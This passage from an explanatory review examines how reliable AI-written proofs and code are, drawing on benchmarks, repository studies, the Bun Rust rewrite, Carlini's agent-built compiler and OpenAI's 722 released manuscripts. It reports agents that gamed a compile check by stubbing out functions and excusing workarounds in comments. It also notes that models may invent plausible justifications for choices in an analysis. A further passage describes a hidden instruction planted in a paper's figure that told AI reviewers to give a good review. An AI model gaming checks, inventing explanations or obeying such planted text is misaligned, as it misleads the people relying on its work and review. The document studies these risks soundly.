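Missing a connection to the literature can also keep a result from being extended. Problem 3 asked for which values of a probability *p* a certain inequality always holds. ProofCouncil showed that it fails for every *p* between 1/3 and 1 except possibly 1/2, and that it holds when *p* is 1/*k* for a whole number *k*. It also proved the cases *p* = 2/*k* with *k* at least 6, which appear to be new. But ProofCouncil didn't recognize that its main tool was a version of a famous conjecture. If it had, it could have used a published partial result to settle every *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶, as the human solution did.

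Missing citations also hide where ideas come from. ProofCouncil's proof for problem 2 followed parts of a paper by Richard Schwartz line by line, down to the labels, without citing it. The referees noted that a journal would probably reject a human author's paper immediately for this.

Citations had improved by October, but the writing was still weak. First Proof reports that only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten proofs had adequate citations, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's proofs had negative average scores for exposition, even though nine of the ten were correct.

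### Length and the position of the first error

If errors build up over a long argument, it matters where they begin. Yang and colleagues looked at this in 34 tasks taken from 11 robotics papers. Finding the best route is often too slow, so engineers use an approximation algorithm and prove that its route costs at most α times as much as the best route, where α is the approximation ratio.

A classic example is a method for touring a set of points and returning to the start. It first connects the points with the shortest possible network, which is no longer than the shortest tour. It then adds links whose total length is at most half that of the shortest tour. Taking shortcuts past repeated visits turns the result into a tour at most 1 + 1/2 = 3/2 times as long as the shortest one. The proof of this bound relies on one lemma for the network, one for the added links and one for the shortcuts,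 and it fails if any of them is false.

The researchers gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 and Qwen3.5 each problem with different amounts of help. GPT-5.2 graded the proofs against the published ones, and people checked its grading. An attempt counted as a success if it scored at least 7 out of 10 for reasoning and, when the model had to find the final ratio, at least 7 for the ratio too. Scores from 6 to 8 meant a sound strategy with repairable gaps, so some successful proofs could still need repair.

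| Help given | Success rates of the four models | Average position of the first error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% to 26% | 24% of the way through |
| Lemmas from the original paper | 29% to 44% | 30% |
| The correct ratio | 18% to 32% | 28% |
| Lemmas and ratio | 32% to 50% | 31% |

Lemmas helped every model, but by very different amounts. Qwen3.5 rose from 9% to 44%, while GPT 5.2 rose only from 26% to 32%. Across the four models, lemmas reduced logical errors from 272 to 230 and errors such as invented assumptions and ignored constraints from 216 to 154. When the prompt also included a generic template for step-by-step reasoning, lemmas still reduced errors like invented assumptions, from 244 to 162, but logical errors rose slightly, from 239 to 255. The clearest benefit was that models stayed closer to the problem as stated.

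The first error usually came early, and it came earlier in settings with lower reasoning scores. Yang and colleagues suggest that early errors lead to further incorrect deductions. That may be true, but chance alone would produce the same pattern. If *n* errors are scattered at random through a proof, the first falls on average 1/(*n* + 1) of the way through, which is 25% for three errors and 20% for four. Without help, the models made about 3.6 errors per attempted proof, so a first error at 24% is about where it would fall if errors were equally likely throughout the proof and none caused another. The link with scores would also appear, because a proof with more errors tends to have both a lower score and an earlier first error.

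The comparison between models also suggests that better reasoning doesn't simply make the first error come later. Without help, GPT 5.2 had the highest reasoning score of the four models, but its first error came earliest, 18% of the way through the proof. These models are older than those in the later First Proof rounds.

None of these studies measures how the error rate changes with the length of a proof or the number of its lemmas. Yang and colleagues give the position of the first error as a percentage of the proof, which doesn't show how long the proof was. In First Proof, the length limit on the known proofs rose from five pages to eight and then twelve, and the scores rose too, but the systems also improved over that time. A direct test would have one model prove theorems of similar difficulty that need, say, five, ten and twenty lemmas, and have referees mark every error and note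 whether it can be repaired.

### Stronger models and open problems

Current models look better on questions with short answers than on full proofs. GPT-5.5 correctly answered every problem in the 2026 AIME, an American school competition. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) found that the model proved 18.1% of the benchmark's research-level computer science theorems over five runs. The two tests also differ in difficulty and scoring method, so the need to write proofs does not explain the whole gap.

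*GPT-6 Astra 做未公開物理題 50 題答對 49 題兼挑出人手答案錯處* (unwire.hk, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 49 of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, though the score covers only its answers, not its derivations. The organisers had at first counted nearly 90% of its answers as correct. When they showed the model the human answers to find out where it had gone wrong, it pointed out subtle errors in some of them, which a review confirmed. A low score can therefore partly reflect experts' mistakes in the reference answers.

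Human graders still find serious errors in proofs that a system's own checks have accepted. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system that entered the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 30 out of 42, just enough for a gold medal. The system's final checks had accepted all six submitted proofs. Official graders gave full marks to four of them and one point out of seven to each of the other two.

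The most impressive recent results are on previously unsolved problems. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known claim about polynomial maps, and said he had found it using Claude Fable 5. Readers can check an explicit counterexample by calculation, without trusting the reasoning that led to it. In August, OpenAI announced results on ten long-standing open problems. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted at the time that none had been peer reviewed and that mathematicians still had to confirm that each formal statement matched the original problem. OpenAI has since claimed several hundred more results.

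Such announcements do not give an error rate, because they leave out the failed attempts. Adamczewski and Bloom avoid this problem in *FrontierMath Erdős* by fixing the list of problems in advance. They chose 68 open Erdős problems for their interest and difficulty and gave five AI models $300 per problem to prove or disprove each one in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the others solved none. This low score does not contradict the seven correct proofs out of ten in First Proof, because every First Proof question had a known solution of at most twelve pages. Nobody knows whether the Erdős problems have short proofs, or even which of the conjectures are true.

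## Observation: real repositories and very large agent-built programs

Nobody reviewed the agents' work in SlopCodeBench or SWE-Milestone. In working projects, people choose which tasks to give an agent, review the result and repair what breaks, so the decline might never appear. Most projects keep a dated record of every change, so researchers can look for the decline there.

### Complexity after a project adopts an agent

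*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 open-source projects on GitHub that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Developers can store instructions for Cursor in a configuration file, and the researchers dated adoption from the first appearance of such a file. Most of the projects adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, and at least half had no more than three contributors.

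A project that adopts Cursor may already be growing quickly, so a before-and-after comparison could wrongly attribute that growth to Cursor. The researchers therefore matched the adopters with 1,380 projects that never adopted Cursor but used the same main programming language and had similar recent activity. They used these projects to estimate how the adopters would have changed without Cursor, then compared this estimate with what happened, a method called difference-in-differences. For example, if complexity rose by 50% in the adopting projects and by 20% in the matched ones, the method attributes a 25% rise to Cursor, because 1.50/1.20 = 1.25.

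In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as expected, but the increase was gone after two months. The rise in total complexity lasted, averaging 41.6% above the expected level after adoption, although the paper's discussion gives 25% for what seems to be the same figure. Static analysers, tools that look for suspect patterns without running the code, gave 30.3% more warnings. Code duplication did not clearly change.

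Total complexity rises whenever a program gets longer, so growth explains part of this increase. In a second model that accounted for how fast each project was growing, Cursor projects collected warnings about as fast as other projects. The extra complexity shrank to about 9%, which means their code was still somewhat more tangled for its size. Complexity rose more in projects where the people who edited the Cursor files had made at least 80% of the commits (saved changes), which strengthens the case that Cursor caused the rise.

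The researchers also estimated that a more complex project adds less code in the following month. This could help explain why the early gain in speed faded, but by their estimate complexity would have to increase about threefold to cancel it. They think many developers became frustrated and stopped using Cursor. The data can't confirm that, because a configuration file shows only that somebody tried the editor.

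### Faults that remain in public code

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) collected 302,579 commits, from 6,299 GitHub projects, whose records named one of five AI tools, for instance as a co-author. They ran static analysers on each changed file before and after the commit. They counted a problem as introduced by AI if it appeared only afterward and on a line the commit had changed.

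About 9% of the commits introduced at least one problem. Of the 484,366 problems introduced, 89.3% were code smells, which are patterns that make code harder to maintain, such as unused variables. The AI tools removed about as many code smells as they introduced (439,817 removed and 432,748 introduced), but they introduced more correctness and security problems than they removed.

The most common code smell, with 41,374 cases, was code that catches every kind of error, sometimes without reporting it. In ArchiveBox, a program for archiving web pages, Claude Code wrote a step that loads a data file and, if loading fails for any reason, continues without reporting the failure. The maintainer fixed it within hours. In an analysis pipeline, the same pattern could cause a silent error when a data file is missing.

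When Liu and colleagues checked the latest version of each project, 22.7% of the problems they could track were still there. The share was almost the same for problems more than nine months old (22.8%) as for those less than three months old (21.3%). Maintainers may remove most problems early and leave the rest, but this is a guess because the two age groups come from different commits. The number of remaining problems grew from a few hundred in early 2025 to over 100,000 in February 2026. Most of that growth must come from the rising number of AI commits, since the share of problems that remained varied little with age.

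A problem also counts as gone if somebody deleted the code around it for an unrelated reason. Two of the researchers inspected 99 reported problems by hand and found that 85.9% were real. None of the study's research questions compares AI commits with human ones, so the 22.7% figure may be high or low by human standards.

The analysers also miss most of the errors that worry researchers. Of the 28,931 correctness problems, 23,856 were names that the code used but never defined. In one case, GitHub Copilot replaced a number with a named constant in Intel's librealsense, software for depth cameras, and never defined the constant. The program stopped with an error when it reached that line, and a maintainer fixed it three weeks later. An analyser can detect a missing definition, but it would not flag *c − x* where the correct formula is *x − c*.

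### A company that doubled its output

Open-source projects often have few people to review changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 at a business software company that had several hundred engineers at a time. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked staff to double the number of pull requests (proposed sets of changes) merged into the project per engineer within a year.

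The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-written. The researchers' main estimate is that AI itself raised output by a factor of 1.46, which is less than the total increase because output also rose for reasons that affected everyone. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces.

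The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly, whereas one would expect it to rise if agents were damaging the code as they did in SWE-Milestone. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The share of pull requests that the company merged gradually fell from 91% to 85%.

These are weak signals of quality, because somebody has to notice a fault before they can revert it, and people were looking less closely:

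| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by half. Because the review rate also fell, the number of pull requests no person reviewed grew about ninefold. He, Agarwal and colleagues read their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they can't rule out harm that appears more slowly. They estimate that bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold and new features 2.1-fold. The rise in bug fixes is a reason for caution, because without the company's list of reported bugs they could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

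Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, where the increase could be due to chance. This would fit with large inherited programs being harder for agents to work on, but the newer repositories also use more modern technology, which could also explain the difference.

Studies of other organisations disagree about how closely people read AI-written changes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that, across 224 organisations, someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap vanished when the data were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most open-source pull requests written by a person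 with AI closed without an explicit review. Yet *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments than those from humans. The extra comments could reflect more careful reading or more problems in the code.

### Unknown authors and voluntary adopters

Repository studies cover real work over months or years, which no experiment on growing programs has done. But they detect AI use from traces such as configuration files and co-author lines. A developer who pastes code from a chat window leaves neither, so some of the code counted as human in these comparisons is machine-written. He, Miller and colleagues therefore describe their result as the effect of adopting Cursor compared with ordinary practice, which already included other AI tools.

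The other difficulty is that teams choose when to adopt AI tools. At the company, early adopters were already submitting far more pull requests than their colleagues before they used AI. Comparing each developer or project with its own past removes lasting differences like this one. But it doesn't correct for a team adopting Cursor in the same month it starts an ambitious new feature, which would have made the program more complex anyway. Neither study found a worrying trend before adoption, but that doesn't rule out a change of plan at the same time as adoption.

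Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, propose a way around both problems. Their paper is a registered report, which publishes hypotheses and methods before there are results. They plan to start with 628,000 bug reports and requests from mature open-source projects and keep those that people resolved before 2021, too early for agents to have written the code. For each, they will restore the project to its state just before the human fix and have agents using three different models write their own fixes. They will then use static analysers to compare the human and agent versions, including how fast technical debt grows across releases.

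This design makes clear who wrote each line, and no team decides which tasks suit an agent. But the agents will work unsupervised. Each task also starts from the code the human developers had at the time, so the agents never have to build on their own earlier mistakes. In that respect the study resembles the independent runs of SWE-Milestone, where agents did well. The models may have seen the real fixes in training, which could further inflate their results. The planned measures cover maintainability, so a tidy fix with a wrong formula would score well.

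### A compiler written by sixteen agents

Averages over thousands of projects include few programs written almost entirely by agents. Two such programs from 2026 are large enough to show what happens when agents write more code than a person could read in the same time.

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes a test of Claude Opus 4.6 at Anthropic. Carlini had 16 agents write a C compiler, a program that translates C source code into instructions a processor can run. The agents started from scratch and worked in parallel on the same code without his active intervention. After nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000 in model costs, they had produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build the core of the Linux operating system for three types of processor. Building Linux is a demanding test because one wrongly translated function can stop the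 whole system from starting.

*Link* (2026), a blog post about the project, mentions limitations of the agents' compiler that Carlini was unable to fix, including a missing part for 16-bit code. Late in the project, new features and fixes reportedly broke working features, as in SWE-Milestone.

Liu and colleagues count 3,957 commits by Claude in the project's repository and almost 500,000 added lines within a few weeks. If that total covers the same kinds of files as Carlini's 100,000 lines, the agents wrote about five lines for every line that remained. Liu and colleagues doubt that people thoroughly reviewed work produced at that speed.

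Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler software, reviewed the result and was generally impressed, according to Willison (2026) in *The Claude C Compiler*. Lattner also argued that design and stewardship matter more when AI automates implementation, and that translating existing programs is becoming a task for AI.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

Three months later, Jarred Sumner tried a translation on that scale. His program Bun runs JavaScript code, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. He had written it in Zig, a language in which programmers release memory by hand. Forgetting to release memory, or releasing it twice, had caused many of Bun's leaks and crashes. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many of these mistakes before a program can run.

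Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how agents translated 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days in May, with about 64 agents running at peak. The model use would have cost around $165,000 at standard prices. Sumner has a stake in the project's success because he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and the agents ran on an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

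Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude writing a guide to translating each Zig pattern into Rust, and then tried the process on three files. For each of the 1,448 files, one agent wrote the translation, two others reviewed it for faults, and another applied the corrections. The reviewing agents saw the change but not the reasoning of the agent that wrote it, so they could not simply adopt its assumptions. None of the code worked at this stage. The compiler then produced about 16,000 error messages, which Sumner's software divided among the agents as a list of tasks.

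The agents took shortcuts here too. When told to get the code to compile, they replaced troublesome functions with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to excuse workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within a few hours. He generally preferred to correct the process that produced the code and let the agents redo the work.

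Bun's existing test suite was written in TypeScript, so it could test both the Zig and Rust versions. On one Linux system, the suite ran 60,624 tests containing about 1.4 million individual checks. Two days after the first full run, the number of test files with failures had dropped from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the translation once every test passed on six platforms and he had confirmed that none were skipped.

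Even so, 19 regressions turned up later, all of which the team has fixed. One that the test suite missed came from a difference between two similar-looking checks. Zig's *assert* always runs the code inside it, but Rust's *debug_assert!* is removed, along with anything inside it, from the version that users receive. One of these checks also added a file to a list, so a feature that worked in the developers' version failed for users. The test suite also missed a regression in which an agent had left a temporary value of 64 where the original used 2,048. This reduced the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded.

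Sumner reports that Claude Code has run on the new version since June and that "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) searched his own copy of Claude Code and found Bun v1.4.0 when the latest public release was v1.3.14. This supports the claim that the translation was in use, but it doesn't show how many faults remain.

In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig, recalls that Sumner used to take on problems he was not yet equipped to solve, with mediocre engineering results. Kelley also has a stake, since Bun has moved from Zig to Rust. If he is right, the 128 old bugs that Sumner counts as fixed in the new version are evidence of a weak original as well as a good translation.

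### An existing program to compare against

The agents that wrote the compiler had to design it. Each new feature depended on earlier agents' choices, and the agents had no finished version to check those choices against. The agents that translated Bun had a working Zig original for every file. An agent could compare a Rust file with the original without understanding the whole program, and if it made a mistake, the next agent still had a correct original to work from. Mistakes therefore had less opportunity to build on one another.

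Both projects had a test oracle. Carlini built tests for his agents, and because C has established compilers, a developer can compile the same program with an old compiler and the new one and compare what the two versions do. These tests check the compiler's output, but they don't show how to organise 100,000 lines of code so that the next feature fits in. Bun's agents, by contrast, copied an organisation that people had already built and maintained. Sumner says that anyone who understands the Zig code will understand the Rust code. As a member of the team, he is well placed to judge, but nobody has measured it.

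The projects differ in other ways that could matter just as much. Sumner had a newer model and about eight times the budget, and he watched the agents closely for most of the 11 days, whereas Carlini deliberately left his alone. A translation is also finished once the tests pass, while a compiler can always support more programs. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains that rewrites usually overrun because the team keeps adding features to the old version, which the new one then has to match. There was little time for that in 11 days. Because the Bun project was a short translation, it shows how well agents can reproduce a large program, but very little about how well they can extend one for years.

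A laboratory moving an old climate model from Fortran to Python is in Sumner's position if it can run both versions on the same inputs. It should expect to inherit the old faults. Bun's agents copied an off-by-one error that caused a crash only after the translation lowered the limit on file names. A laboratory writing a new analysis has no earlier version to copy or compare against, so it is closer to Carlini's position, but it usually lacks anything like the existing compilers he could check against.

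### Where field and experiment disagree

The two kinds of evidence agree only partly about structure. Programs in SlopCodeBench became more complex faster than human repositories did, and Cursor projects became about 9% more complex than their growth would explain. But duplication nearly doubled in SlopCodeBench, while it did not clearly change after projects adopted Cursor. In public repositories, AI tools removed as many code smells as they introduced. Human involvement may explain the difference, because a maintainer can ask an agent to clean up a file, and nobody did this between checkpoints in SlopCodeBench.

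The studies also differ on whether complexity matters. He, Miller and colleagues estimate that it slows later work, while in SlopCodeBench a program's erosion was almost unrelated to whether it passed the next checkpoint. This may be partly because the SlopCodeBench programs are small, and partly because one study measures how much code is added and the other whether the code is correct. A project can add less code each month and still get every change right.

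The studies disagree most about regressions. In SWE-Milestone, regressions accumulated until the agents made almost no further progress. At the company, output kept rising for ten months, and the share of changes that developers reverted did not increase. Better models are unlikely to explain the difference, because the best result in SWE-Milestone came from Claude Opus 4.6, which was available for only the last few months of the company study.

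Either the company's tests and developers caught most of the damage and repaired it, or some of the damage is still there and nobody has noticed. The company's records, unlike SWE-Milestone's tests, show only the faults that led somebody to act. To find out which explanation is right, researchers could draw a random sample of merged AI-written changes and have experts test each one against what it was supposed to do. Until somebody does, a research group has reason to be cautious about relying on the company's flat revert rate, because the company has customers who complain when a feature breaks, while the group has no customers to report a wrong regression coefficient.

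## Incidents and surveys: what researchers risk

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Mathematicians began sorting through them that evening, and within a day OpenAI had withdrawn three. Unlike the software company's records, which show only that developers reverted a change, this release shows publicly how one fault invalidated other work.

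### One sign error, three withdrawals

OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and grouped the manuscripts it chose to publish into 372 families. A family can include a main result, its consequences, companion arguments and alternative proofs, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

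According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), OpenAI said that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others used. A construction is a mathematical object built to have certain properties. If the object lacks them, any proof that starts from it fails. In its explanation, OpenAI mentioned no separate mistake in the other two manuscripts.

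One of the three withdrawn manuscripts concerns abelian eightfolds, eight-dimensional objects defined by polynomial equations. Few readers could tell from a statement about such objects that its proof had a sign error. Each manuscript now carries a notice that explains the gap, which someone may still fill.

OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs, correcting statements, clarifying hypotheses and dependencies, and updating one obsolete citation. Researchers who cite a theorem from these manuscripts need to check whether their own argument still holds if OpenAI corrected the theorem's statement or added a hypothesis, but not if it only repaired the proof. The total of 14 does not show how many manuscripts had each kind of revision.

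Later coverage does not report more withdrawals. The blogger thezvi, in *New Math from OpenAI*, counts 719 remaining manuscripts, and a later article by the news site Infobae still reports three withdrawals. Infobae also cites The Conversation as saying that OpenAI corrected other papers for faults that had invalidated their conclusions, which sounds more serious than the list of revisions.

Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Infobae credits outside experts, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit. Either way, OpenAI's checks before publication missed it.

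### A reversed condition with a local repair

Two months earlier, a similar error had done much less damage. In an August 2026 note, Sienicki and Sienicki pointed out a reversed condition in one of the ten proofs in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, and a local repair fixed it.

An error in a proof can sometimes be fixed without changing anything after it. Suppose a proof says "choose a number smaller than 10", but every later line uses the fact that the number is larger than 10. Replacing "smaller" with "larger" makes the proof correct, because the later steps already relied on the right condition. But if the later steps do use a number smaller than 10, the same correction breaks all of them.

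A reversed condition or a wrong sign can be a slip of a single symbol, so the size of an error on the page is a poor predictor of how much work it will undo. Although noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) reports that each of the ten August results came with a formal proof that a machine can recheck, the release still contained the reversed condition.

### Five years for Chang's group

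A sign error led Geoffrey Chang's group to retract five papers. It went unnoticed for about five years, from the first of those papers in 2001 until 2006, whereas OpenAI's sign error was noticed after one day.

Part of the difference is that mathematicians can check a proof by reading it, whereas readers of Chang's papers saw a protein structure but not the program that had processed the measurements. OpenAI's release also drew worldwide attention. A laboratory that uses an agent to write a conversion script for its own data is in Chang's position, because nobody outside the group will read the script and its output looks reasonable.

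The number of results researchers must withdraw because of an error is roughly the rate at which they produce work that depends on it, multiplied by the time it goes unnoticed. Chang's group published about one affected paper a year for five years. A group producing one dependent analysis a week with the help of AI agents would reach the same total in five weeks. A group that works faster must therefore also find errors sooner to keep the number of withdrawals from rising.

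### How scientists check generated code

Whether anyone notices errors in AI-written code depends on what scientists do with it. In *More code, less validation* (December 2025), O'Brien and colleagues surveyed 868 scientists who program. They asked which AI tools respondents used, how productive the tools made them feel, and whether they followed practices such as testing, code review and version control.

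Students and less experienced programmers were the most likely to use the tools. Most users preferred general chat tools such as ChatGPT to tools made for programmers. People who had less experience or followed fewer of the checking practices tended to report larger productivity gains. The strongest predictor of a reported gain was how many lines of generated code a person typically accepted at once.

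O'Brien and colleagues worry that scientists may be judging productivity by how much code they get rather than how much they have validated. Someone who accepts 200 lines at a time feels faster than someone who accepts ten, but has more to check. A less worrying possibility is that beginners report larger gains because they do gain more, having been slower without help.

The survey relied on self-reports, and nobody inspected the respondents' code, so it cannot show that those who accepted more lines published more errors. It also came before most of the 2026 agents, which edit whole projects without showing the user each block of code, so their users, if anything, accept more lines at once.

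### False findings

A finding can be false even when the mathematics is right. In October 2025, OpenAI's Kevin Weil wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that "open" there means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed, which was useful but not a discovery. Checking the proofs line by line would not have revealed the mistake.

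The August results had a milder form of the same flaw. OpenAI had said that there had been no progress on the main result for each problem in at least a decade. Experts spent days reading the nearly 250-page paper and, according to Scientific American, found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent work without properly citing it.

Nobody knows how many of the October manuscripts contain false theorems. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most to be correct or correctable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the majority without a proof in Lean. About 42% of the main results have one, but none of the three withdrawn manuscripts did. Alex Townsend of Cornell also suspects that readers will find more errors. Both were making informed guesses after seeing only part of the material.

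### Retraction

OpenAI could withdraw three preprints with little harm to itself, but a retraction stays on an individual scientist's public record permanently. The recent cases connected with AI mostly involve references, which are easier to check than code or proofs.

Retraction Watch's *'Give this paper a good review'* appears alongside reports of several retractions over faulty references. The *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted a paper on AI in the pharmaceutical industry because it cited references that do not exist. Its only author, a high school student, had used generative AI to find and understand sources and had not verified them before submission. Taylor & Francis retracted an editorial by the editors of one of its education journals. At least nine of the editorial's 31 references cited articles that don't exist or gave the wrong journal or authors, and the editors could not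 explain how the errors got there. Invented references can be a sign of AI use but do not prove it.

In both cases, an outsider could confirm the error by looking up a title. A wrong sign in an analysis script leaves no such trace in the published paper, so a scientist who hasn't checked the script may go years without a retraction, as Chang did, while others build on the result.

### Later work built on an error

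The October manuscripts include a claimed theorem about the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study prime numbers. The Riemann hypothesis says where certain zeros of this function lie. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* describes the theorem as a weaker version of the hypothesis, under which the function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. thezvi notes that this weaker version would be enough for many purposes. A large amount of number theory could build on the theorem, and if it is wrong, all of that work would lose its support at once, like the 99 analyses that share one faulty helper.

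Mathematicians can limit this damage by stating an unverified machine-written result as an explicit assumption. Number theorists have long proved theorems of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then ...", which remain valid even if the hypothesis turns out to be false. Researchers who analyse data rarely write "assuming that our preprocessing script is correct", although their conclusions depend just as much on that assumption.

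Withdrawals are also easier to handle if people can find everything that depends on the withdrawn work. OpenAI issues corrections as new versions and keeps the old ones public, so an author can cite a particular version and later see what changed. But someone who downloaded a manuscript on 6 October would have to return to the repository to learn that OpenAI had withdrawn it. OpenAI has said future publications should better describe how proofs depend on each other.

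The families also offer some protection, because an alternative proof may be correct even if the first one fails. A family with two independent proofs of the same theorem is safer than one with a single proof and five results that depend on it, though both add to the manuscript count.

### Authors who cannot explain their results

Someone who writes a proof usually knows how it works, which part was difficult and what would happen if a hypothesis were dropped. When a model writes the proof, the people who publish it may not know these things.

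OpenAI's proof for the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, came with Lean code. In a study published online on 6 October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the code does not match the written paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's. OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs, which suggests that nobody at the company had worked out the argument themselves.

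On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved part of the Yang-Mills problem, which asks whether a theory central to particle physics has a sound mathematical basis. OpenAI has not released the 1,147-page proof. A committee of five physicists is deciding what to do with it, and they have said they first want to be convinced that it is correct. They were not yet convinced when OpenAI announced the result.

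Several mathematicians suggested to Scientific American that the model had posed some of the problems itself. They doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of these problems, which were very specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine on this point.

A researcher with a much smaller machine-written result can end up in the same position. If a referee asks why the analysis excludes certain samples, the researcher can ask the model, but the model may make up a plausible reason instead of giving the actual one. Without an independent understanding of the work, the researcher can't tell whether the objection is minor or fatal.

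### The cost of checking

Three hours of computing can produce a paper that takes an expert days to read. First Proof's second batch used two or three referees per proof. At that rate, the 722 manuscripts would need about 1,400 to 2,200 referee reports, and few mathematicians are qualified to write any particular one.

Just finding the relevant papers takes effort. According to another Infobae article, Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut called the roughly 40-page list of summaries overwhelming. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his area of number theory. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal verification in Lean. Peter Woit complains in *Slopocalypse*, a blog post from that week, that the release was so disorganised that he went through a long list before realising it covered only a fraction of the papers.

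Unclear writing adds to the work of checking a paper. Melissa Lee of Monash University describes a senior colleague who tried to read the manuscript on a problem that had long interested him. He found it so hard to understand that he would have rejected it immediately as a referee, according to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки*. A journal editor could have sent such a paper back for rewriting, but once it is public, anyone who wants to know whether the problem is solved has to work through the unclear writing themselves.

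Townsend thinks OpenAI should have first announced the manuscripts verified in Lean. That would have spared readers much of the line-by-line checking, though they would still have had to judge what the results mean. An independent advisory group of mathematicians had recommended that AI companies disclose which model they used, their prompts and the computing cost. OpenAI gave an average computing cost but not the cost of each problem, and did not publish the prompts or name the model. Sutherland argues that claims about what the model did with a single prompt should count as unverified until others can reproduce the results.

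Referees under this pressure may ask a language model to read the paper for them, and some authors have tried to exploit that. Retraction Watch reports that Nick Brown, who investigates suspect papers, found a hidden instruction in a figure for any model reading the paper to give it a "balanced but ultimately good review". The instruction was in tiny type that matched the colour of the graph. The paper had already appeared in a biomechanics journal, and the publisher has since retracted it.

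### Objections and welcomes

Mathematicians had begun to organise before the October release. The Leiden Declaration of June 2026 named five risks. In September, more than 8,000 people signed a joint statement criticising OpenAI for announcing its Navier-Stokes proof without taking time to write it up properly or cite earlier work. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, warned in an open letter that the race to solve problems could undermine the purpose of mathematics. After the October release, the Association for Human Mathematics called on mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

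Woit argues that mathematicians earn credit for solving open problems because solutions have usually brought new understanding. A company that solves hundreds of problems at once gets the credit, but if nobody can follow the proofs, they have not yet brought that understanding.

Others were delighted. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a person who had proved the result on the zeta function would win "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked". Michael Douglas of Harvard said the day began a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better. But Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the texts as AI slop.

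Kontorovich praised what the theorem says, while Woit objected to how OpenAI published it, so both could be right. The supporters' case depends on whether mathematicians can learn from the results and extend them. OpenAI says this has already happened with the disproof of another Erdős conjecture, which it released in May, and it has promised to pay for workshops and conferences on the new results. Mathematicians cited by Infobae think understanding all the material could take months or years.

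### Why incidents give no error rate

The three withdrawals are 0.4% of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4% with the 14 revisions included. Neither figure is an error rate, because nobody has published how many of the manuscripts experts have read from beginning to end. If experts had carefully read only 100, and all 17 problems were among those, the rate among the manuscripts they read would be 17%.

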